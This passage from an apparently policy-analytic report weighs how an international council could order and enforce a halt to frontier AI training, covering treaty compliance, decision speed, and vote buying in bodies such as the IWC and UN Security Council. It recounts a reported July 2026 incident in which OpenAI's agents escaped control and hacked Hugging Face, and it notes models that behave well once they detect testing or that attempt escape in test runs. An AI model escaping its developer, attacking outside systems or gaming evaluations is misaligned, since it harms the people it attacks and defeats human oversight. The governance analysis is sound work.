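| Pressure from another power | Threat of war | Weak | American fishing sanctions | Trade restrictions | Mostly the other power |
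| Outcome | No agreement | Most powers joined, but not the United States | Large fall in catches, then Japan left | Near-universal compliance | |

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, particularly since several tend to occur together. For instance, giving up CFCs cost so little mainly because substitutes were cheap. Still, the cases rule out some simple explanations. Low cost is not enough to make a leading power join, since the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority when no company had yet opened a mine. Blocking rights are not enough either, since the Authority's Council offers many of them.

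The effect of letting a state opt out depends on the danger. Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium lets it stay in the treaty while it continues whaling, and the few hundred whales it kills each year don't undo the restraint of other countries. The ozone layer could also withstand some continued use of methyl bromide by American strawberry growers. An AI training halt is different if the fear is that a single developer could build something uncontrollable. If the United States could exempt itself by objecting, the other members would still have the institution but not the protection they wanted from it.

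Side payments brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol on ozone, but both countries were much poorer then. The United States doesn't need such payments, and China probably doesn't either. In return for halting training, each would want the other to halt too, and no one else can offer that.

Pressure from another power seems to be the most important condition for a leading power to obey a decision that hurts its interests. In 2003, for example, the World Trade Organization ruled against American tariffs on steel, and the European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within weeks. But the United States later blocked new appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

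Only China could put comparable pressure on the United States over AI, and vice versa, although states that control chip production could help either of them. A council might therefore hold one power to a halt if the other was in the majority and was halting too. A vote against both would be very hard to enforce. Even the more favourable case looks doubtful, because in 1946 the United States, then the strongest state in the world, led the majority on international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union continued its bomb programme anyway.

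### Whether states join only what they already mean to obey

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, points out that governments keep most of their treaties but also choose which ones to sign. If they sign only treaties that require what they already intended to do, near-perfect compliance is not evidence that treaties change behaviour. The paper measures an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argues that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

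A simple version of the reasoning has two states that restrain themselves each year. By doing so, each state gives up *c* and provides the other with a benefit *b*, so both gain *b* − *c* a year as long as the agreement lasts. A state that cheats gets *b* for one year without giving up *c*, after which the agreement collapses and both get nothing. If a government values next year's gains at a fraction *d* of this year's, keeping the agreement is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth *b*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating only if *d* is at least *c*/*b*.

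Under a shallow agreement, each state might lose 1 a year by restraining itself and receive 5 in return. It gains 4 overall and will comply even if it values next year only a fifth as much as this one. Under a deep agreement, it might lose 24 and receive 30. The gain rises to 6, but a state will now comply only if it values next year at least four-fifths as much as this one, and a leader facing an election might not. If one year of secret training could give a country a permanent lead, the threat that the agreement would collapse afterwards would do little to deter it.

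The argument fits most of these cases well. The Montreal Protocol required the United States to do something that was in its interest anyway. The states that rejected the seabed moratorium went on as before, and the Soviet Union never agreed to the Baruch Plan. The whaling treaty is the exception. Japan joined in 1951, when the Commission was still a group of whaling states. Newcomers later changed what the treaty required, and Japan stayed for decades after it lost the main vote. A body whose majority can change may therefore bind states more than they intended, which gives a cautious government a reason not to join.

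Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that governments that had formally promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade were much less likely to do so. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these governments already differed from those that hadn't made the promise, and that this accounted for most of the effect. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared governments that had made the promise with otherwise similar ones that hadn't, and still found a difference. The promise probably had some effect, but this evidence concerns currency rules, which are very different from rules on a country's most valuable technology.

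Another reply is that agreements can become stricter after states have joined. In 1987 the ozone treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. By 1992 its members had agreed that these countries should stop almost entirely by 1996. Those countries might well have refused that target in 1987. But by 1992 substitutes were cheaper and the evidence of damage was stronger, so governments' own interests had changed along with the treaty.

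For a halt, the most important reply to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom is that a state's intention to obey may depend on what its rival does. The United States and China might each be unwilling to stop while the other continues, although both would prefer that neither continued. Each would then sign an agreement that it meant to keep, and the agreement would still change what both of them did, because it would give each some assurance about the other. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument doesn't rule this out, but it does imply that the assurance has to come from inspection and credible penalties, since a majority vote provides neither.

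### Where Washington and Beijing stand on outside judgment

The American position is the clearer of the two. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, and he gave it a similar warning a year later. The Straits Times reports that Trump has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax" and told the UN in September 2026 that they were vastly overblown. Two months later, in Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist" regulation.

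The administration accepts some outside checks, such as external auditors under the White House accord and testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, but neither arrangement gives another government a veto.

China has voiced much more support for international governance of AI, but none of its proposals described here would let foreigners inspect a Chinese data centre or halt a Chinese training run. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI, and China has since founded its own organisation in Shanghai. Supporting an institution commits a state to little before the institution's powers are decided, and the 2023 text also stresses respect for national sovereignty. Foreign researchers can test many Chinese models without Beijing's permission because the developers publish the weights, but only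 after training has finished.

The United States and China have both rejected outside rulings on matters they cared about. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua by supporting rebels and mining harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague rejected China's main claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling null and void.

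The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful precedent. Under it, the United States and China both admit international inspectors to chemical plants, though neither controls the organisation that sends them. When the United States was about to miss the final deadline of 2012 for destroying its stockpile, the other members voted 101 to one, with only Iran against, to let it finish late with extra reporting. It finished in 2023. But the American law that carries out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress attached similar conditions to an AI treaty, a president could keep inspectors out of the data centres they most needed to see.

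### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a frontier state carrying out a decision that it had opposed and that set back its interests. More statements from Washington or Beijing would add little, since a government that expects never to lose a vote can promise to respect the result. The first such decision could be minor. Suppose an agreement required developers to report serious incidents to an international body within three days, and the body ruled that an American company had reported one late and must delay its next model by a month. If Washington enforced the delay, that would be better evidence than any of the four older cases. The same would be true if Beijing enforced a similar ruling against a Chinese company.

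Another test would be for the two governments to let each other's experts, or neutral ones, inspect a single data centre to check how many chips it has and how long they run. Governments that refuse this for one building are unlikely to accept it for a whole industry. If they agree, the next test is whether inspectors who ask to see something the owner wants to hide are allowed to see it.

A change of government would help show whether an agreement constrains states or whether they join only agreements they would have followed anyway. If one American president joined an agreement and a successor who disliked it still obeyed, the agreement would account for some of that compliance. A Senate vote would provide earlier evidence, because a later president would find it harder to abandon a treaty backed by 67 senators than an agreement that depended on one administration's support.

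Seabed mining may show whether leading powers obey such bodies before a dispute over AI does. If an American-licensed company mines metal from the international seabed and processors in member countries refuse to handle it, the Authority's members will have shown that they can penalize a power that defies the Authority without having joined it. If the metal sells easily, governments considering outvoting the United States on a training halt should expect it to ignore them.

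## Whether wider membership makes decisions too slow

A large council might act too late even if leading powers were willing to obey it. Each extra member is another government that must be consulted and might object, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want rule changes to need agreement from as few parties as possible. Whether they are right depends on how quickly a halt would be needed and whether the number of members usually causes delay.

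### How fast a decision may have to be

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length grows by about 4 per cent in a week, 19 per cent in thirty days and eightfold in a year. The IAEA Board took almost fifteen months to report Iran, and a delay that long would allow roughly a thirteenfold increase. If capability keeps to this trend, a council that decides within a week is fast enough, however many members it has. A sudden improvement in training methods would leave less time.

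An incident can unfold much faster, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. According to Antena 3's *Modelele AI „evadate” ale OpenAI au petrecut 4 zile pe internet*, OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, or two or three a minute. They reached Hugging Face's systems around 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

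*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, divides the response to a crisis into three stages: recognising it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. In July, recognition alone took eleven days from the start of the hacking. Outsiders could hardly have recognised the crisis faster, since most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released. A council of any size would have known on 16 July that something serious had happened, but not which company to stop.

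Earlier signs had appeared inside OpenAI. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) shows that agents first gained indirect access to the internet on 26 May, and that on 4 July their activity caused an outage, after which the company revoked credentials and fixed a flaw. If OpenAI had been required to report the outage within three days, a council would have heard about it before the attack began, which would have saved more time than removing members from the council.

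The engineers on both sides have to stop an attack that moves at this speed, because no council could vote quickly enough. The council would decide afterwards whether the company may go on training the same kind of model, and a few days' delay matters much less for that decision.

The 2014 Ebola epidemic shows that a large membership isn't always to blame for delay. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned officially of cases in Guinea in March but took over four months to declare an international emergency, in early August (Busby, Grépin and Youde, 2016, *Ebola*). The WHO has more than 190 members, but they don't vote on such declarations. The Director-General alone has the authority to make them, on the advice of a committee of experts.

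### What research finds about size and speed

In *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer* (2013), the political scientist Heidi Hardt compared how quickly four regional organisations started seventy peace operations between 1991 and 2009. She measured the time from a formal request by the UN Security Council or the host country to the operation's start on the ground. She also interviewed fifty ambassadors and asked how often they talked to one another outside formal meetings.

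| Organisation | States on the deciding committee | Average response, in months | Informal contacts per ambassador each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 15 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Organization of American States | 35 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 56 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| European Union | 27 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

(Hardt gives 53 for the African Union, which seems to be its whole membership at the time. Its Peace and Security Council has 15 elected members.)

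The OSCE's committee was twice the size of the EU's and acted more than six weeks sooner on average. Hardt argues that this is because ambassadors who know and trust each other reach agreement faster. The EU's ambassadors met formally at least twice a week and were less inclined to socialise afterwards. About 85 per cent of the people she interviewed said their most important negotiations took place informally. The Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014) reports that in one case a friendship formed at a regular lunch for female ambassadors led Serbia's representative to argue with her own government in favour of keeping the OSCE's mission in Kosovo.

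With four organisations, this is suggestive at best. The difference between the EU and the others was significant only at the 8 per cent level, which is weaker than researchers usually require. The Global Observatory's review of Hardt's later book, *Time to React*, adds that she did not allow for differences between operations. A government will probably think longer about sending troops than about sending a few civilian advisers. The review also questions whether faster is always better, since peacekeepers who arrive quickly may not have enough rifles.

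Hardt's study can't show how much majority voting would help, because she describes all four as bodies in which every member can block a decision. Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito, Jonas Tallberg and Magnus Lundgren examined voting rules directly in *Decision-Making in International Organizations* (2022). They counted the decisions that the main bodies of 30 organisations made from 1980 to 2011, and compared each year's total with the same organisation's past output. They could then test whether an organisation became more productive after changing its rules, without treating the EU as better than the whaling commission because the EU makes hundreds more decisions a year.

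Organisations that relied more on majority voting increased their output in the long run. The number of member states had no clear effect in the main results, and in alternative calculations it sometimes appeared to raise output and sometimes to lower it. Organisations that gave more authority to international officials made fewer decisions on average, perhaps because governments then spend time supervising the officials.

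These findings are consistent with the idea that vetoes delay decisions more than large memberships do, but they don't prove it. The researchers counted decisions but did not time them, so a body that passed fifty resolutions after years of argument would score well. Their measure of size is also a poor match for the choice between a small council and a large one, because for the UN they counted the decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council but the membership of the whole organisation.

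Some evidence favours smaller groups. Forethought's rough notes on voting describe a survey in which people who had worked at international organisations rated regional ones as better at solving problems than global ones. They also thought that consensus rules made organisations worse at it. However, regional organisations may do better because their members have more in common, and a council of the United States and China would have few members but deep disagreements.

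### Letting action start before the vote

Large organisations can act quickly if they don't need every member to agree. Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* that states hand tasks to international officials in response to the costs of cooperation, which are greater in larger organisations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single member can request a challenge inspection of another.

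Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a site in another member country. The OPCW's 41-member council then has twelve hours to stop it, and can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the council, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting country nor the one facing inspection may take part. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead. The host can dispute the boundaries of the site and conceal unrelated secrets, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. So even a reluctant host should have inspectors on the site about a week after the request.

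No government used this procedure in the convention's first 28 years. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing, or that the other side would demand one in return. A rule that allows action in twelve hours is little help if no government wants to be the first to use it. For AI, it might be better to let the head of the inspectorate request inspections too, so that no country has to accuse another.

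The draft treaty with a fifteen-seat council relies on such an official. If waiting would create a security risk, its Director-General can immediately change the limit on training, the permitted size of chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by majority vote.

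This gives one official great power over the world's most valuable companies, though only for a month. The draft doesn't rule out reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day. A treaty that adopted the procedure should forbid that, because otherwise the official could keep renewing a change without the Council's approval.

The 24-hour rule has a different drawback. Polat, in *Constitutions of international organisations*, studied the rules of more than 110 organisations and notes that limits on discussion speed up decisions but can leave members less time to exchange information and challenge each other. A government with a large AI institute could question the Director-General's evidence in a day, but one without specialists would mostly have to trust it.

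### The July incident in three councils

Suppose a treaty had been in force in July 2026 that allowed companies to train frontier models but required a halt if AI agents escaped their developer's control and attacked outside computers. The earliest useful date for a decision would have been 21 July, when OpenAI's responsibility became public. In the table, each body is assumed to have had the power to order a halt and to have used the voting rules already described.

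| Deciding body | Earliest halt if nobody objects | If the United States objects | Most likely source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, by consensus | 21 July | No halt | A veto by either power |
| Fifteen members, by majority | 21 July, by the Director-General | 22 July, by a vote of the Council | A dispute over which companies must stop |
| All 193 UN members, by majority | About 27 July | About 27 July | Calling the meeting, speeches and drafting |

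The two-member council could be the fastest of the three, because it could act as soon as two governments agreed. But they might well disagree about whom to stop. The United States could veto a Chinese proposal to halt only OpenAI, to keep Chinese companies from catching up, and China could veto a US proposal to halt everyone, on the grounds that its companies had done nothing wrong. No deadline would force them to settle, and under MIRI's draft the head of the technical body could not overrule them.

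The two governments' actual response was even slower. In late September, about two months after OpenAI's announcement, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The United States would have one of the council's fifteen votes, and eight votes would be enough for a decision. But the Director-General's emergency powers might not suit this case, because they cover general limits and not orders to a particular company. Lowering the limit for everyone would stop companies that had no part in the attack, and their governments would object. An emergency change made on 21 July would also lapse on 20 August. OpenAI didn't publish its technical report on the incident until late August, so members would have had to vote on an extension without it.

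The date for the full conference comes from the UN's response to the invasion of Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution the next day. The Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly, which Russia couldn't block because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes. The Assembly met on 28 February. On 2 March, six days after the invasion, it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. The Security Council has only 15 members but never passed such a demand.

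Hardt gives a smaller example from the EU, where negotiations on a naval mission against pirates stopped because Cyprus, one of 27 members, would not allow any cooperation with NATO. They resumed only when the others agreed to use the EU's own equipment.

A conference on AI would probably take longer than six days, because delegates would have to decide whether a technical report described a real loss of control, whereas everyone could see that Russia had invaded Ukraine. But even a two-week delay would let the length of tasks AI can complete grow by only about 8 per cent, while a veto could delay a halt for years.

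The comparison is a little unfair to the two-member council, which would never order a halt that one of its members had already refused to carry out. Under majority voting, the United States might ignore a halt it had voted against, as Russia ignored the General Assembly's demand. The two-member council would be faster when both powers want to stop, but a majority vote of fifteen would then take only a day or so longer.

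### How long the treaty itself would take

The number of countries might matter more when governments negotiate the treaty creating a council than when the council decides on a halt. A treaty binds only the countries that consent to it, so a majority vote cannot speed up the negotiation.

Arms control between two powers has often been slow. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1982 and signed it in 1991. Dozens of governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone in about nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. They had already agreed on a framework convention in 1985, and the ozone treaty threatened nobody's security. These cases suggest that the number of parties affects speed less than how much they have to give up, though few treaties have combined many parties with large concessions.

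The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 best illustrates the case for starting with a few members. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Talks on a complete ban had dragged on since 1958, largely because of disputes about inspections. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain dropped underground tests from the plan and agreed on a text in ten days. The treaty came into force that October, and about a hundred other countries signed within months.

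The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly, mainly because they could detect atmospheric tests from a distance and so didn't need inspectors. A treaty to halt AI training couldn't do the same, because nobody can yet measure a training run remotely. If inspections cause most of the delay, two governments may need nearly as long as twenty.

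The timetable is tight in any case, since the length of tasks AI can complete would grow eightfold in the year that Guterres allowed for agreeing on a framework. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that even once an international organisation exists, rapid progress will make it hard for its standards to keep up.

### Starting small and the problem of latecomers

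*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tracks for the summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. A small core group of leading AI countries would handle the risks of the most advanced systems, with leading companies also taking part, while a broader set of countries would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. The core group would review its entry criteria periodically, and the staff could grow with the membership.

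A two-track arrangement would suit summits, which bind nobody. It would be harder to defend in a body that orders halts, since the countries on the second track would have to accept the first track's decisions about risk. The core group would also choose the summit's hosts and set the agenda for its own track, so it would have little reason to give newcomers much influence.

A small group may become less adequate over time because better methods keep making training cheaper. By 2030, companies in many countries might be able to afford a run that only American and Chinese companies could afford in 2026, and the founders would then need those countries' cooperation.

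States that join later might ask for more than they would have at the start, because they would have their own companies to protect and would have had no part in writing the rules. France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which would have held back their younger nuclear programmes. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Existing members can also resist expansion, because every new vote reduces their power. The UN Security Council has grown only once, from 11 seats to 15 in 1965, although the UN has gained more than 70 members since then.

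The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can be persuaded to join a treaty late, but its founders had to renegotiate the terms before China and India would join. The delay was tolerable because a few more years of CFCs would not destroy the ozone layer. An AI treaty could hardly offer a large country an extra ten years of unrestricted training.

It therefore seems best to let a small group start the treaty, even if the council it creates is larger. The United States and China could begin a halt on their own, under a treaty that already provided for a fifteen-seat council and majority rule. The other seats would open on a fixed date, or once forty countries had joined, without a further vote that either power could block. Both powers might refuse to give up their vetoes in advance, but they would be more likely to agree while they still needed other countries' help with enforcement than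 after those countries had signed.

### Timing a rehearsal

Governments could test much of this without a treaty. They could give officials from two countries the facts of the July incident in the order they became known, ask for a decision on a halt, and time each stage. They could then repeat the exercise with fifteen countries and with fifty, under consensus and majority rules. If the larger groups took weeks longer even with majority voting, the argument for a small council would be much stronger. If officials spent most of the time working out what had happened, governments should put more effort into rules for reporting incidents and worry less about the number of seats.

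The channel between Washington and Beijing will provide a more realistic test when the next serious incident shows whether the affected government warns the other within hours or weeks. If a warning takes weeks to pass between two governments, limiting the council to those two would not make its decisions fast.

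## Whether smaller states would vote independently and with enough knowledge

A council whose other members can outvote the frontier states is only useful if those members use their own judgment. Some might vote as a powerful patron wants in return for money or technology. Others might vote independently but be unable to judge the evidence for a halt.

### What a seat brings in

Researchers have looked for bought votes mainly in the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members serve two-year terms and can't stand again immediately. This lets researchers compare the aid a country gets during its term with the aid it gets before and after. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) studied American aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001 and found that it rose by 59 per cent on average while a country was on the Council.

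The timing makes an innocent explanation less likely. Aid rose by nearly 170 per cent in the years when the New York Times wrote most about the Council, and not at all in the years when it wrote least. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and can't know whether a crisis will fall within their term. Aid also went back to about its old level when the term ended, which it probably wouldn't have done if donors had simply noticed the country's needs. Aid from UN agencies rose by only 8 per cent on average, which could be chance.

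International lenders seem to favour members too. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) examined 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries took part in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme in 34 per cent of the years they spent on the Council and 28 per cent of other years. The gap shrinks to about four percentage points after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Members' loans also came with fewer conditions, but they were no larger. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009), using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that members also got more World Bank projects, but not larger loans.

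These three studies measure money but not votes. For *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (2021), Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected every member's vote on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. In years when an elected member voted with the United States every time, its American aid was about 42 per cent higher than its record would predict, and its IMF and World Bank loans were each about 51 per cent higher. Members that disagreed even once got no clear increase. The United States seemed to reward friendly governments with its own aid and less friendly ones through the two lenders, where American voters were less likely to notice.

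### Changed aid and changed votes

Even these results don't show that any government changed its vote. A government that already agreed with Washington could collect the money for voting as it already planned to. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, makes a related objection to the earlier research on Council membership. Most Council votes are unanimous, so they reveal little about which governments would have voted differently without the aid.

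Dippel looked instead at the International Whaling Commission, where Japan wanted to end the whaling moratorium and the United States, Britain and France wanted to keep it. He compared countries' votes from 1991 to 2006 with the aid they received from all four. In each of the two years after a country joined the pro-whaling side, Japanese aid to it rose by about $9 per inhabitant, and it then stayed at the higher level. Aid from the other three donors fell by a similar amount, but it began falling before the country changed sides. Some countries may therefore have turned to Japan because they were losing other support.

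Small Caribbean islands account for much of the Japanese result. Antigua and Barbuda voted with Japan on a third of proposals in 1994 and on all of them in 1997. Japan's payments are a plausible reason for the change, but persuasion could also explain it.

A few anecdotes come closer to showing pressure. After Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in 1990, the American secretary of state sent Yemen's ambassador a note: "That is the most expensive vote you have ever cast." The United States then cut all $70 million of its aid to Yemen. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland also repeat a journalist's claim that the IMF threatened Zimbabwe with new conditions after Zimbabwe failed to back one resolution on Iraq, and that Zimbabwe then supported eleven.

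But pressure sometimes fails when the stakes are high. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain needed nine votes for the Council to approve invading Iraq. Six elected members were undecided: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. Mexico sold most of its exports to the United States, and Chile was waiting for an American trade agreement. The sponsors still couldn't find nine votes, and France had also threatened a veto. They withdrew their text, and Chile got its trade agreement that June.

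Votes are probably cheapest to buy when a government cares little about the issue. Antigua had no whaling industry to protect or close down. A government that regarded the danger from AI as science fiction might sell its vote as cheaply as Antigua perhaps did, but one that thought its people's survival was at stake would ask for much more, if it sold its vote at all.

The required majority matters too. Japan's side never came near the votes it needed to end the whaling moratorium, but in 2006 it won, by a single vote, a declaration that needed only a simple majority. A high threshold would make it harder to buy enough votes for a halt aimed at a rival's companies, but it would also make any halt easier to block. If a council of fifteen needs ten votes to stop training, a frontier state on the council has to win over only five other members to block a halt, compared with seven if eight votes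 are enough to stop training.

### Dependence on a frontier state's technology

A frontier state could influence votes on AI without spending anything. The United States could delay a chip export licence, China could postpone a loan for a data centre, and either could discourage its companies from expanding their cloud services in a country. Researchers would find this much harder to detect than aid, because governments publish how much aid they give but rarely how long each country waits for a licence. Open models reduce the problem a little, since nobody can take back a copy that a country has already downloaded.

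In the whaling dispute, a country that lost British aid could seek aid from Japan instead. If the United States and China both opposed a halt, a country that depended on American chips and Chinese loans would have no rival patron to turn to.

India's membership of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, shows how hard it is to predict a state's vote from this kind of alignment. The American ambassador invited India to join in January 2026, and it signed on 20 February, weeks after the two governments announced a trade deal, according to Deccan Herald's *Pax Silica Alliance* (2026). The timing suggests that the two may have been linked, but India also had its own reasons to join, such as attracting chip factories and relying less on Chinese minerals. CIOL's *India Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Coalition* (2026) notes that officials gave no details of how the group would operate.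 In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration that treats protecting these supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Joining didn't stop India's foreign minister from criticising supply-chain chokepoints between those two signatures. The signatories in February included Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Britain, according to *'Historic milestone': India-US sign declaration on key AI initiative 'Pax Silica'* (Sengupta, 2026). Of these five, only Singapore and the Emirates backed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. None of these governments has yet had to vote on something that would cost an American company money.

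### What a delegate would have to judge

A delegate can vote sensibly on a trigger finding without knowing how to build a model, but has to know what can go wrong with a test. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions and tools. It may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. It may also behave badly only because the testers gave it an unusual opportunity to do so.

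The number of test runs also matters. A model that tries to escape in 14 per cent of runs has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 20 test runs without trying. With 1,000 test runs, a model that tries in 0.3 per cent of runs has about the same chance of passing, and that rate could still mean many attempts a day if a company runs millions of copies.

Some of the best evidence would have to stay secret. A report showing that a model can design a dangerous virus may contain part of the design. A list of flaws a model has found in banking software would help thieves until the banks fix them. Companies also guard their training methods, and intelligence agencies would not want to reveal how they found a hidden data centre. MIRI's two-member council could invite other states to see sensitive information, but the council would choose which states to invite.

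Few governments could check the evidence themselves. The main network of government AI testing bodies began in November 2024 and had ten members in December 2025: Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Canada, Australia and Kenya. Kenya was the only African member, and there were none from Latin America. Even counting every EU country, only 35 of the 193 UN members took part. India and China have their own bodies outside the network.

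Membership also tends to overstate a state's ability. Australia joined a year before it announced that it would set up an institute. Britain's institute has over a hundred technical staff but still needs American permission to test American models.

A state that can't test models has to rely on someone else's summary of the evidence. If that summary comes from the US government, the state may vote as the US government wants, without a bribe or threat, because it has seen no other evidence.

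### Whether the frontier states would judge better

American and Chinese officials would know more than those from smaller states, but they would also have companies, and perhaps a military lead, to protect. If their government wanted to keep training a model, their finding that it was safe would be less reassuring.

In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence to the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Few of the elected members could collect comparable intelligence, but several wanted to give UN inspectors more time. American investigators later found no stockpiles. The members with less information had made the better decision, partly because they could listen to inspectors who worked for neither side.

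States without frontier AI aren't always impartial. Malaysia might want to protect its data centres, and France might welcome a halt that stopped only the companies ahead of Mistral. But their interests differ, so they are less likely to push the whole council in the same direction.

We can estimate this roughly with a method from the French mathematician Condorcet, who studied majority decisions in 1785. Suppose a model is dangerous, a halt needs eight votes out of fifteen, and each member independently has the same probability of recognising the danger. The table compares this council with one where a frontier state and five states that depend on it vote against a halt whatever the evidence.

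| Chance that an independent member recognises the danger | Chance of a halt if all fifteen are independent | Chance of a halt if six always vote against |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 7% |
| 80% | Over 99% | 44% |

Fifteen poorly informed members voting independently would do better than nine well-informed ones facing a bloc of six. Knowledge still matters, because if each member recognised the danger only 40 per cent of the time, a fully independent council would order a halt in just 21 per cent of cases. The figures in the middle column are too optimistic, since members who read the same misleading report would make the same mistake.

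### Remedies that other bodies have tried

Small states could share a regional seat that has a permanent technical office. The IMF's board works this way for most countries. Barbados shares a seat with Canada, Ireland and nine other Caribbean states, so it always has a director and staff representing it on the board. But the director must cast all the group's votes together. Canada has about two-thirds of those votes, and a Canadian normally holds the post, so Barbados can't vote against Canada. An AI council could avoid this by grouping states of similar size and letting each director split the group's votes.

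Advisers paid from the common budget would help states that have no testing institute. The World Trade Organization (WTO) must offer legal experts to developing countries in trade disputes, but those experts work for the WTO, so they have to stay neutral and can't argue a country's case. A group of governments therefore set up a separate legal centre in Geneva in 2001, funded mainly by richer members. In 2004 it helped Bangladesh bring the first WTO complaint by one of the world's poorest countries, against Indian duties on batteries, and India dropped the duties within a year. An AI council would probably need neutral advisers to explain the tests and others who work only for the states that ask for their help.

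The organisation preparing for a complete ban on nuclear tests is a good precedent for equal access to evidence. It runs a worldwide network of sensors and shares the data with every state that has signed the treaty, along with its own analysis for those without specialists. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, so no government had to rely on an American or Chinese agency to confirm them. The treaty has never come into force. AI evidence would be harder to share, because it would come from inside companies and some would be dangerous to publish. Delegates could read the most sensitive files in a secure room, under the same rules for all members, instead of receiving copies.

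Long terms would give delegates time to learn and reduce governments' need to please other states before a re-election. But they suit individual experts better than states. Other states would have reason to pay a government with a nine-year seat for its vote throughout the term, and that government could still replace its ambassador at any time. Long terms don't stop experts from favouring their own countries, either. Judges at the International Court of Justice serve nine years, but Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) that judges sided with their own country in about 90 per cent of the cases it was involved in.

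Secret ballots look like the most direct remedy for vote buying, since the buyer can't check how a state voted. The UN General Assembly elects Security Council members by secret ballot, and governments sometimes break their promises. Australia lost its 1996 bid although it thought it had enough pledges to win. But secrecy hasn't removed the influence of money. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win seats.

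Although Japan was accused of buying votes, it asked the whaling commission for secret ballots every year from 2001 to 2006. Dippel suggests that pro-whaling governments might have asked for less in return if their votes were also hidden from their own citizens, most of whom reportedly didn't support whaling. Secret ballots on halts could likewise lead governments to accept less for their votes, and citizens have a strong claim to know how their government voted on a danger to their lives. It would be better to reserve secret ballots for appointing the chief inspector and to publish the votes on halts.

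The advisers and the shared evidence seem the most useful of these, and both could start before a treaty exists. Neither would protect a country that fears losing its chip supply. To do that, the treaty would have to forbid members from cutting supplies in retaliation for a vote, and suppliers would have to publish their licensing decisions so that others could spot a pattern.

### Testing both worries

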